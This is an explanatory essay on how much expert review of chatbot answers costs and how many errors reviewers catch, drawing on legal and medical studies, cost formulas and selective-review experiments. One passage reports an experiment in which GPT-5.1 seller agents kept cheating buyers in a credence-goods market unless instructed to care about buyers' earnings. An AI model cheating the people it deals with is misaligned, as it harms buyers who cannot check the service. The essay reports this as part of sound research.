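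Patwardhan and colleagues don't count the time spent reviewing a human's work, although firms often review that too. If a senior lawyer would spend 109 minutes checking a junior's draft anyway, the task takes 513 minutes in total without AI, and the threshold falls to about 21%.

Their assumption that an expert must start again whenever a draft fails is probably too pessimistic, because she may only need to correct a paragraph. Even with GPT-4o, review would save time if fixing a failed draft took less than about 83% of the time needed to start again. The definition of a usable draft is also strict, because a draft can be good enough without being better than an expert's. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing drafts bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18% of all its drafts. If the expert redid only those, she would work about 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

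*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much GPT-5 speeds up an expert under two extreme assumptions. If every failed draft needs redoing, the expert works 1.12 times as fast. If failed drafts take no time to fix, she works 3.56 times as fast. A perfect model could hardly do better, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work. Lijo also points out that GDPval assumes the reviewer catches every unsatisfactory draft, so the study doesn't measure the consequences of mistakes she misses.

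As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the total time. With GPT-5, if the expert fully redoes each failed draft, review takes 30% of the expected time. If a model were as fast as GPT-5 but 90% of its drafts were usable, the expert would finish 2.6 times as fast as without it, and review would take 71% of the expected time.

The graders compared the AI's version with a human's, so their review times may overstate how long it takes to read one draft. The times may also understate how long a professional would take to review a draft before putting her name to it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks and records assisted work more fully, including setting up the task, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

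Patwardhan and colleagues probably underestimate the absolute costs, because they used median wages for experts who averaged 14 years' experience. Higher rates wouldn't change the thresholds if they raised the cost of reviewing and the cost of doing the work by the same proportion. The thresholds are averages across all 44 occupations, so individual tasks can differ from them. A contract that takes an hour to write and 40 minutes to check has a threshold of 67%. The threshold would be much lower for a design that takes a week to draw, which may take only a morning to check.

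### Services with a professional behind them

Some companies sell AI output with a professional's involvement, so the client doesn't have to find a reviewer. The scope of the professional's review varies considerably.

Garfield is a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts. The solicitors' regulator for England and Wales authorised it in 2025. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before court action and up to £50 for documents such as claim forms. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work. Philip Young, a solicitor and co-founder of the firm, planned to check every output at first and only samples later. The system handles one kind of claim and doesn't suggest case law, which also limits what can go wrong.

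Doctronic, an American company, lets patients describe their symptoms to an AI system for free and then offers a video visit with a doctor, which cost $39 in 2025. The doctor can question the patient as well as judge the AI's text, so she may discover symptoms the patient left out. In a pilot in Utah announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI also renews prescriptions for $4. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

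Both companies therefore planned to have a professional check all of the early outputs and fewer of the later ones. A client told that a solicitor or doctor backs the service could reasonably assume that one had read her letter or request. She would have to ask whether one had, and whether the professional looked at her facts or only at the AI's draft.

### Whether fixed prices lead to shallow review

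A fixed price limits how long a reviewer can spend before the company loses money. At £282 an hour, £7.50 pays for about a minute and a half of an experienced solicitor's time, and £2 pays for 26 seconds. At the $115 wage in the table, $4 pays for two minutes of a doctor's time and $39 pays for 20 minutes, if the company keeps nothing for itself. Checking a £2 letter carefully would therefore cost Garfield far more than £2.

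A short review can still be a good one. A solicitor who reads the same kind of reminder all day knows where the mistakes usually are, and a fixed price rewards her for learning to find them quickly. Unusual cases are riskier because they take more work for the same price. A tenant with an odd tenancy agreement could pay the standard fee for a review that assumes an ordinary agreement.

Paying reviewers by the hour removes the incentive to rush but doesn't guarantee careful work. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their time, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI's answers. A company spokeswoman said some had been caught doing this. A review produced this way may look thorough but add little expert judgment.

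The client usually can't tell how carefully the reviewer worked, but she could hire one who is liable for missed errors, which makes carelessness more expensive. In Dulleck's laboratory market, liability did more than any other factor to make sellers provide enough service. But a reviewer who accepts liability will want more time or more money, so a very low price with full liability is plausible only if errors are rare or claims are small.

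There is little direct evidence on how much fixed fees affect experts. Hosking's crowd workers, who earned a fixed fee per pair of answers, missed most factual errors, but they weren't experts and the study had no group paid by the hour.

### How many specialists there are

Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as it can supply, according to Dagens PS. He benefits if his company's experts seem scarce, but the rise in advertised pay is consistent with a shortage. Mercor has plenty of applicants despite the shortage. Contrary Research reports that the company had assessed 468,000 people by February 2025 in 20-minute video interviews conducted by AI.

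A large pool of professionals may include too few who can review a particular answer. The lawyers in JudgmentBench could skip tasks outside their expertise. When they reached a task about summarising a credit agreement for a regulatory filing, they skipped it 22% of the time, but they never skipped one about motions to exclude evidence from a trial. A buyer who needs someone to review a credit agreement summary has fewer lawyers to choose from and may have to pay more.

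AI laboratories also compete with clients for experts' time. A doctor or lawyer who can earn her usual wage by grading AI answers at home, without seeing patients or signing anything, may want more than that to review advice for a member of the public. The laboratory can spread the cost of her work across millions of future answers, while the client bears all of it for a single answer.

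## How many errors expert reviewers catch

Experts miss errors too, but if the tenant finds a lawyer to read the chatbot's reply, she will probably treat the lawyer's approval as final. In a recent medical study, reviewers had very low recall, which is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds.

### Errors that medical reviewers missed

In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), 20 people reviewed 541 chatbot replies about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The researchers had prompted the model to insert an error in 140 of them. The reviewers marked factual errors one section at a time, where a section was usually a paragraph or list item. The researchers then compared these marks with two answer keys, one based on the judgment of medical professionals and the other on that of fact-checkers.

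| First reviewers | Recall, medical key | Recall, fact-checkers' key | Marked sections that were errors, medical key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 AI researchers | 37% | 35% | 90% |
| 6 students in medical training | 22% | 23% | 89% |
| 8 medical experts | 12% | 11% | 80% |

To build the keys, the researchers accepted a section's label if all its reviewers agreed and an error check by GPT-5 did not contradict them. They sent 834 sections, nearly all the disputed ones, to adjudicators. Reviewers had disagreed about 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389.

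This method could overstate recall, because an error that every reviewer and GPT-5 missed usually didn't reach an adjudicator and so isn't in the key. It could also understate recall, because the medical adjudicators read the comments of whoever had flagged the section. If they had seen no error or were unsure, they then had to judge the section again, assuming the comments were correct. About 20% of their judgments changed to "error" at this point, and some of those errors may not be real. But the fact-checkers had to look for evidence, and their key gives almost the same recall.

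The adjudicators also used a broader definition of an error. Under their instructions, the first reviewers didn't need to verify references, while adjudicators could count a false citation or missing information as an error. So some of the "missed" errors were ones the reviewers hadn't been told to look for.

The ranking of the three groups is weak evidence about their skill, and it doesn't show that AI researchers know more medicine than medical experts. AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each reply, while medical experts could rely on memory. The groups also reviewed different, non-random sets of sections, and the AI researchers worked on a related project, so they may have known better what to look for. The figures do suggest that an expert who relies on memory can miss a lot.

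Cecil and Freedman found a similar problem in MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers that specialists had checked. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the specialists had passed, and medical adjudicators agreed that 51 contained errors. Some errors were trivial, but one was about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

Asking reviewers for an overall verdict hides even more errors. Among the short replies with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". A lawyer who tells the tenant that the reply "looks fine" may have formed the same kind of general impression.

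### When experts agree

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than the share of errors they catch, but agreement can be high when that share is low. Pairs of Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers agreed on 85% of sections, mostly because neither had marked an error.

Physicians also agree less than raw agreement rates suggest. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, 186 physicians judged whether replies met specific criteria. OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians were split on 22.5% of cases and unanimous on the rest. But the physicians judged that a criterion was met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering yes at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time.

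Psychiatrists agreed even less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, using detailed scales after practising together for 90 minutes. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities they rated. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

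The psychiatrists' agreement was among the worst on replies about suicide and self-harm, but their scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point on a five-point scale. Reliability can be low when most replies get similar scores. The result means that the psychiatrists' scores were a poor guide to which replies were better, not that one psychiatrist usually thought a reply dangerous and another thought it excellent.

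Some of the disagreement was about what a good reply should do. One psychiatrist gave a high score for setting boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. She gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More training might have made their scores more similar, but only if one of them adopted the other's standard.

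Experts agreed with one another more closely in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three communication experts rated the support offered in 200 conversations on 21 qualities, and agreed more than crowdworkers did. Their median weighted kappa, a measure similar to the intraclass correlation, was 0.58. The support came from people rather than chatbots, so the different material may partly explain the experts' higher agreement.

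How well the experts agreed depended heavily on the question. They agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's feelings (0.76), both of which they could see in the text. They agreed much less on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those feelings (0.29). Experts can therefore agree most easily when they share a standard and the answer depends on something observable.

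Expert reviewers also need the same facts to agree. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Two tenancy lawyers who know the length of a tenant's fixed term should agree on the notice period, but they may still reasonably disagree about whether she should negotiate with her landlord.

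### Confidence is a poor guide

Asking experts how sure they are may not help a client decide which one to believe. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to read short descriptions of management research and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. The editors were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and were not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

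Taking the majority vote raised accuracy only to 41.6%, even after the researchers excluded the 31 of 120 descriptions with tied votes. The study tested judgments of research ideas, not of AI answers. A journal's prestige is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, so an editor who rated a good idea highly would be counted as wrong if a minor journal had published it. Confidence may be more useful where experts regularly learn whether they were right.

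### When the AI misleads the expert

Reviewers who see an AI's answer may adopt its mistakes. In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce this loss.

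Wrong AI suggestions tend to mislead experienced reviewers less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

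Correct AI suggestions probably raised accuracy, so these drops overstate the harm from wrong ones compared with having no AI. But wrong advice can still make experts less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

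A chatbot that is usually right can still help experts overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's answers and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

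The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. The table shows what the physicians did when either they or the AI, but not both, had been right.

| | AI right: physician adopted its answer | AI wrong: physician kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

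Sources that seemed to support the AI made it more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. But the physicians judged the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so physicians who were already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. The right-hand column covers only 48 decisions, and there was no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

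Asking reviewers to write down their own answer first should reduce the AI's influence on them, but there is limited evidence that it improves the final decision. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In Chanda's study, the physicians all answered first, but when the AI was wrong they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers.

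The written answer is still useful as a record of which decisions changed. In Chanda's study, physicians changed at least 133 of 736 decisions after seeing the AI's answer. A second expert who examined only the changed decisions might catch many of the 23 harmful changes, but would not see most of the 105 decisions that were wrong both before and after. Writing an independent answer also uses much of the time that reviewing an AI draft is supposed to save.

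### Checklists

A checklist can stop a reviewer from approving a whole reply on a general impression. For the tenant's question, it might require the lawyer to confirm that the rule is in force, look up the cited section, check the length of the fixed term and name any exception the reply leaves out. Each of these checks has an observable result, unlike a general question such as "Is this good advice?"

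But a list of criteria doesn't guarantee consistent judgment, as the psychiatrists' detailed scales showed. Experts may also be unable to write down everything they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to make a language model imitate nine experts' scores for business proposals (*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, 2026). Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about her background improved the match for only one of the nine. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so their accounts may not have matched what they did. None of these studies tested whether a checklist raises recall, so a buyer would have to measure that separately.

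### Two reviewers and shared misses

Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of the errors, and whether one misses an error has no bearing on whether the other does. They both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, so their combined recall is

$$1 - (1-0.6)^2 = 0.84$$

In practice, it will usually be lower because some errors are harder to spot than others. If each reviewer has recall $r$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the combined recall is

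$$1 - \left[(1-r)^2 + \rho\,r(1-r)\right]$$

When $\rho$ is 0, this gives 84% again. When it is 1, both reviewers miss exactly the same errors and the second adds nothing.

For example, suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are fluent, plausible statements like the 90-day rule. Each of two reviewers catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the fluent ones, which still averages 60%. Together they catch 99% of the obvious errors but only 51% of the fluent ones, or 75% of all errors.

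| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | Half the errors obvious, half fluent | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 83% | 60% |

In the middle column, three reviewers find slightly fewer errors than two reviewers whose misses are independent. A second reviewer who works differently may therefore help more than one with the same training and habits as the first. For example, one lawyer could look up every source while another, without seeing the first lawyer's notes, identifies what the reply left out.

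A language model can be a cheap additional reviewer. In new runs by Cecil and Freedman, GPT-5 typically found 67% of the errors in the medical key and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59%, compared with 21% for the average human reviewer. The comparison favors the models, especially GPT-5, because GPT-5's earlier flags had helped to build the key. GPT-5 also missed errors that people caught, and a model may be wrong about the same things as the chatbot it is checking.

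More reviewers also produce more false alarms, so an adjudicator has to decide which reported errors are real. She can reject false alarms, but she usually won't see an error that nobody flagged. Her decisions aren't conclusive either. When two of Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

### Measuring recall with seeded errors

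A buyer can estimate a reviewer's recall, the share of errors she catches, by planting known errors among the answers she checks. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, which implies a recall of about 25% to 35%. EduPanel's experts did better, catching 44% of planted errors in assessments of teaching videos.

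Seeded errors also let a buyer estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her estimated recall is 60%. If she also finds 12 real errors, there were probably about 20, so about eight are still in the answers. But with 20 seeded errors, her true recall could plausibly range from about 40% to 80%. With 100 seeded errors and the same 60% result, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

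The estimate for real errors is reliable only if the planted errors are equally hard to find, so the best ones to plant are mistakes that chatbots have made and other experts have confirmed, such as the 90-day reply. The reviewer shouldn't know which answers contain planted errors, and the buyer has to remove any the reviewer misses before a client reads the answers.

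## Deciding how much review to buy

The tenant could pay a lawyer to check the 90-day reply, but the lawyer might miss the mistake, and a different reply might have had no mistake to find. Whether the fee is worth paying depends on how likely a reply is to be wrong, how much she would lose by acting on a wrong one, and how likely the lawyer is to catch the mistake.

### When review pays

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is seriously wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $r$ the reviewer's recall and $c$ the cost of the review. A buyer who accepts every answer expects to lose $pL$ on each. With review, she expects to lose $p(1-r)L$ to the errors the reviewer misses. She also pays $c$ and bears the average cost of false alarms, $a$, which arise when the reviewer rejects a correct answer. Review is therefore cheaper when

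$$p\,r\,L > c + a$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for businesses that use software to read invoices and bank statements.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of answers are seriously wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review costs $250 and there are no false alarms. Review then prevents 3% of the possible loss on average, so it pays when that loss exceeds about $8,300. The table shows how this threshold changes.

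| Chance that the answer is wrong | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $83,300 | $41,700 | $27,800 |
| 5% | $16,700 | $8,300 | $5,600 |
| 20% | $4,200 | $2,100 | $1,400 |

False alarms raise the threshold. If the reviewer rejected 10% of correct answers and each false rejection cost the buyer $1,000, the threshold would rise from $8,300 to $11,500. Correcting the errors that the reviewer finds also costs money, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in its model. If each correction cost $500, the $8,300 threshold would rise to $8,800.

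The rule compares average losses, which suits a firm with thousands of answers better than a tenant with one. If losing $8,000 would mean losing her home, she may be right to pay for review even below the threshold. She may also be unable to afford the $250, even if the review is worth the price.

### How long the review should last

A buyer can also choose how much of the reviewer's time to pay for. In a model of office work, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review removes the same share of the remaining risk. The best review time is then

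$$t = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{\kappa\,p\,L}{w}$$

where $w$ is the cost of an hour of review and $\kappa$ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. If the fraction is below 1, the buyer should skip the review.

If an hour of review costs $250 and catches 60% of errors, and an answer has a 5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, the best review length is about 85 minutes, which catches 73% of errors. Doubling the loss to $40,000 adds only 45 minutes, because the remaining errors are harder to find. At the same 5% risk, a short review is worth buying once the potential loss exceeds about $5,500, compared with $8,300 for a full hour. A lawyer may spend the first 20 minutes learning the facts, so very short reviews are probably worse value than the formula implies.

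An hour of review also delays the reviewer's other work, so it is harder to justify when she is busy. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, as risky drafts became more common and the queue grew, the chance of error at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%. An overworked reviewer who is behaving sensibly may therefore skip more drafts just when more of them are wrong.

### Estimating the error rate

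The buyer's main difficulty is not knowing how often the answers are wrong. If she assumes 5% and the true rate is 1%, she will pay for many reviews that aren't worth their price. If the true rate is 20%, she will accept answers she should have had checked.

An expert can estimate the rate by reviewing a random sample. If each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, $n$ answers are all correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound, $U$, is the error rate at which a sample with no errors would occur only 5% of the time:

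$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no errors in 60 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the same calculation for side effects that never appear in a trial.

At $250 each, 60 reviews cost $15,000. If they found a single error, the bound on the error rate would rise to nearly 8%. A bound near 1% takes 300 reviews that find no errors, which cost $75,000. By Lonkar's calculation, a bound of 0.1% takes about 2,995, which would cost almost $750,000.

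The bound applies only to answers like those in the sample, so a new version of the chatbot may need a new sample. Similar answers also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Lonkar warns against treating several invoices from one supplier as independent, and likewise 60 replies about the same notice period may all be right or all be wrong.

### When the reviewer misses errors

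The calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing comfort from finding none. The same applies here, because with imperfect recall the bound becomes roughly

$$U \approx \frac{3}{n\,r}$$

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 60 reviews that find no errors put an upper bound of about 8% on the error rate. Getting the bound back down to 5% takes 100 such reviews, which cost $25,000. If reviewers catch only 12% of errors, the rate Cecil and Freedman measured for their medical experts, the bound from 60 reviews is about 40%.

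A buyer deciding whether to keep paying the same reviewer can partly avoid this problem, because the benefit of review depends on how often the reviewer finds an error, which the sample measures directly. If the reviewer found none in 60 answers, her reviews probably prevent at most 5% of the possible loss, so they aren't worth $250 for losses below about $5,000. But a buyer deciding whether to use the answers at all also needs to know about the errors the reviewer would miss.

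Measuring recall requires buying independently verified answers. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studies buyers who must choose whether to release an original answer or a reviewer's version. In some cases, one well-chosen verified answer would settle the choice, but a buyer who doesn't know which one can expect to pay for about half of the unresolved answers before finding it.

### Who can pay for the sample

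The tenant has no reason to spend $15,000 estimating a chatbot's error rate when she could have the answer she received reviewed for $250. For a firm that gives 10,000 similar answers a year, the same estimate would cost $1.50 per answer. An insurer could spread the cost over many firms' premiums, and a regulator could publish the result for everyone.

A firm may still buy too little review if its customers bear the losses. Suppose a wrong answer costs a tenant $20,000, but the firm expects to compensate only one in ten affected tenants. Each wrong answer then costs the firm $2,000 on average. If 5% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, a $250 review saves the firm an average of $60. The average saving is $600 if the tenant's full loss is counted.

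*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) shows that a firm would choose the socially best level of checking if its expected liability equalled the damage. In this example, a firm that pays in only one case in ten would have to pay $200,000 each time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu add that one firm's checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that help others, so even a careful firm captures only part of the benefit. They predict that companies will hire experts mainly where liability is high. These results are theoretical, and neither paper measures the amount of review that firms buy.

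### Four ways to choose what to review

A firm can choose to review only some of its answers. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A wrong answer costs $50,000 on the 100 high-stakes questions and $2,000 on the rest, and the error rate is 5% in both groups. The chatbot hedges 200 answers, which include half of the wrong answers in each group. As before, reviewing an answer costs $250 and catches 60% of errors.

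| Answers reviewed | Number | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | $250,000 | $204,000 | −$46,000 |
| Random sample | 60 | $15,000 | $12,240 | −$2,760 |
| Hedged | 200 | $50,000 | $102,000 | $52,000 |
| High stakes | 100 | $25,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 |

Reviewing the high-stakes answers works best here because the stakes differ so much. If every wrong answer cost the same, reviewing the hedged answers would be better, as long as they were wrong more often than the others. If the chatbot hedged at random, reviewing the 200 hedged answers would lose $9,200.

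The random sample loses a little money directly, but it is the only one of the three partial strategies that shows how often the chatbot is wrong overall. A firm that reviewed only hedged answers would never learn about mistakes in confident ones, so it makes sense for a firm to add a small random sample to whichever strategy it chooses.

Non-experts can often judge stakes better than correctness. The tenant knows her home is at risk even though she can't judge the law. Patients have a harder time judging stakes. Participants in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how serious their scenarios were.

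### Experiments with selective review

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing cases for review. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and judged whether each change of drugs began a new stage of treatment. Clinicians had already settled every case, so the researchers could simulate reviewing the patients in different orders.

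In one study, clinicians who reviewed patients in random order had to check 81.9% of them to leave no more than 5% of all patients with an uncorrected error. Starting with the patients for whom the model's stated confidence was lowest reduced this to 62.2%, and the researchers' own method reduced it to 44.6%. A reviewer who knew which patients had errors would have needed to check 29.8%.

Their method estimates the chance that a judgment is wrong from clinicians' earlier corrections of similar ones:

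$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

Here $n$ is the number of similar judgments that clinicians have reviewed, $e$ is the number they overturned, and $\pi$ is a starting estimate. If the starting estimate is 20% and clinicians overturn three of the first eight judgments, the new estimate is 3.8 out of 12, or 32%.

The method worked because errors clustered in a few types of cases. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors. A firm could look for similar clusters, such as questions about recently amended laws. However, the simulation assumed that clinicians were always right. The method also needs many similar cases, which a tenant with one question doesn't have.

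Confident mistakes are harder to select for review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ranked answers to financial questions by how uncertain the model's output appeared. Reviewing the most doubtful 20% caught 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, while reviewing a random 20% would catch about 20% on average. Methods that read the model's internal states caught 26–40%, but customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't see those states.

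### Advice as a credence good

Economists have also modelled AI advice as a credence good, with sellers who may cheat. In Erlei's experiment, a buyer earned 10 points minus the price if a seller solved her problem, and 1.6 points if she stayed away. Half of the problems needed the expensive treatment. If a seller always provided the cheap one and charged 3 points, a buyer would gain 7 points half the time and lose 3 the other half, for an average of 2, which is more than the 1.6 she would earn by staying away. A service that fails half the time can therefore be better than none if it is cheap enough. But the buyer in this game loses only the price when the treatment fails, whereas bad legal advice can cost her far more than its price.

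Without liability, 44–50% of buyers approached an AI seller and 66% approached a human one. With liability, both figures were 77–78%. When the sellers were AI, liability also raised the combined income of buyers and sellers from less than 40% of the possible maximum to over 80%.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) replaced the human buyers with GPT-5.1 agents as well. One-off markets mostly broke down unless sellers were liable or were told to maximise everyone's combined earnings. Over 16 rounds, falling prices attracted most buyers, but sellers kept cheating unless they were told to care about the buyers' earnings. The AI buyers looked mainly for low prices and overlooked the sellers' incentives to cheat. A tenant who asks an AI agent to choose her adviser may therefore get a cheap one who serves her badly.

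The sellers in both studies always know what the buyer needs, so neither study can show how much review to buy when the main risk is an honest mistake.

### Accepting an unreviewed answer, or doing without

Some answers aren't worth using even with review. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need to check AI output may cancel most of its value to lawyers. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) notes that low-stakes tasks require little checking but core legal work requires a lot. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* objects that Yuvaraj's argument rests on no robust new evidence. The cost of checking and the value of a correct answer vary too much between tasks for one conclusion to cover them all.

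The next table compares the options using the invented numbers from earlier: a 5% chance of error, 60% recall and a $250 fee. Gains and losses are relative to doing without the answer.

| Loss from acting on a wrong answer | Average cost if accepted unreviewed | Average cost with review | Do without if a correct answer is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $200 | $330 | $210 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $650 | $680 |
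| $100,000 | $5,000 | $2,250 | $2,370 |

If a wrong answer would cost the buyer $4,000, she should accept the chatbot's answer without review as long as a correct one is worth more than about $210 to her. If a wrong answer would cost her $100,000, she should pay for review, but only if a correct answer is worth more than about $2,370. Below that, she is better off ignoring the chatbot, because the reviewer will still miss some errors.

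A buyer can also reasonably accept an unreviewed answer when they can easily test it or undo what they did based on it, since both reduce the loss from a mistake. A tenant could use a chatbot's draft to ask her landlord for a repair, then correct it if he points out an error. She has more reason to pay for a review before permanently signing away a legal claim.

People who don't use the chatbot's answer can still get help elsewhere. If a tenants' organisation offers free advice and the call takes an hour that the tenant values at $25, the $8,300 threshold falls to about $830. She also has time to wait for that call, because she doesn't have to move until the tribunal orders it. The Oxford participant whom the chatbot told to lie down in a dark room could not safely wait for a review, and would have done better to seek emergency care.
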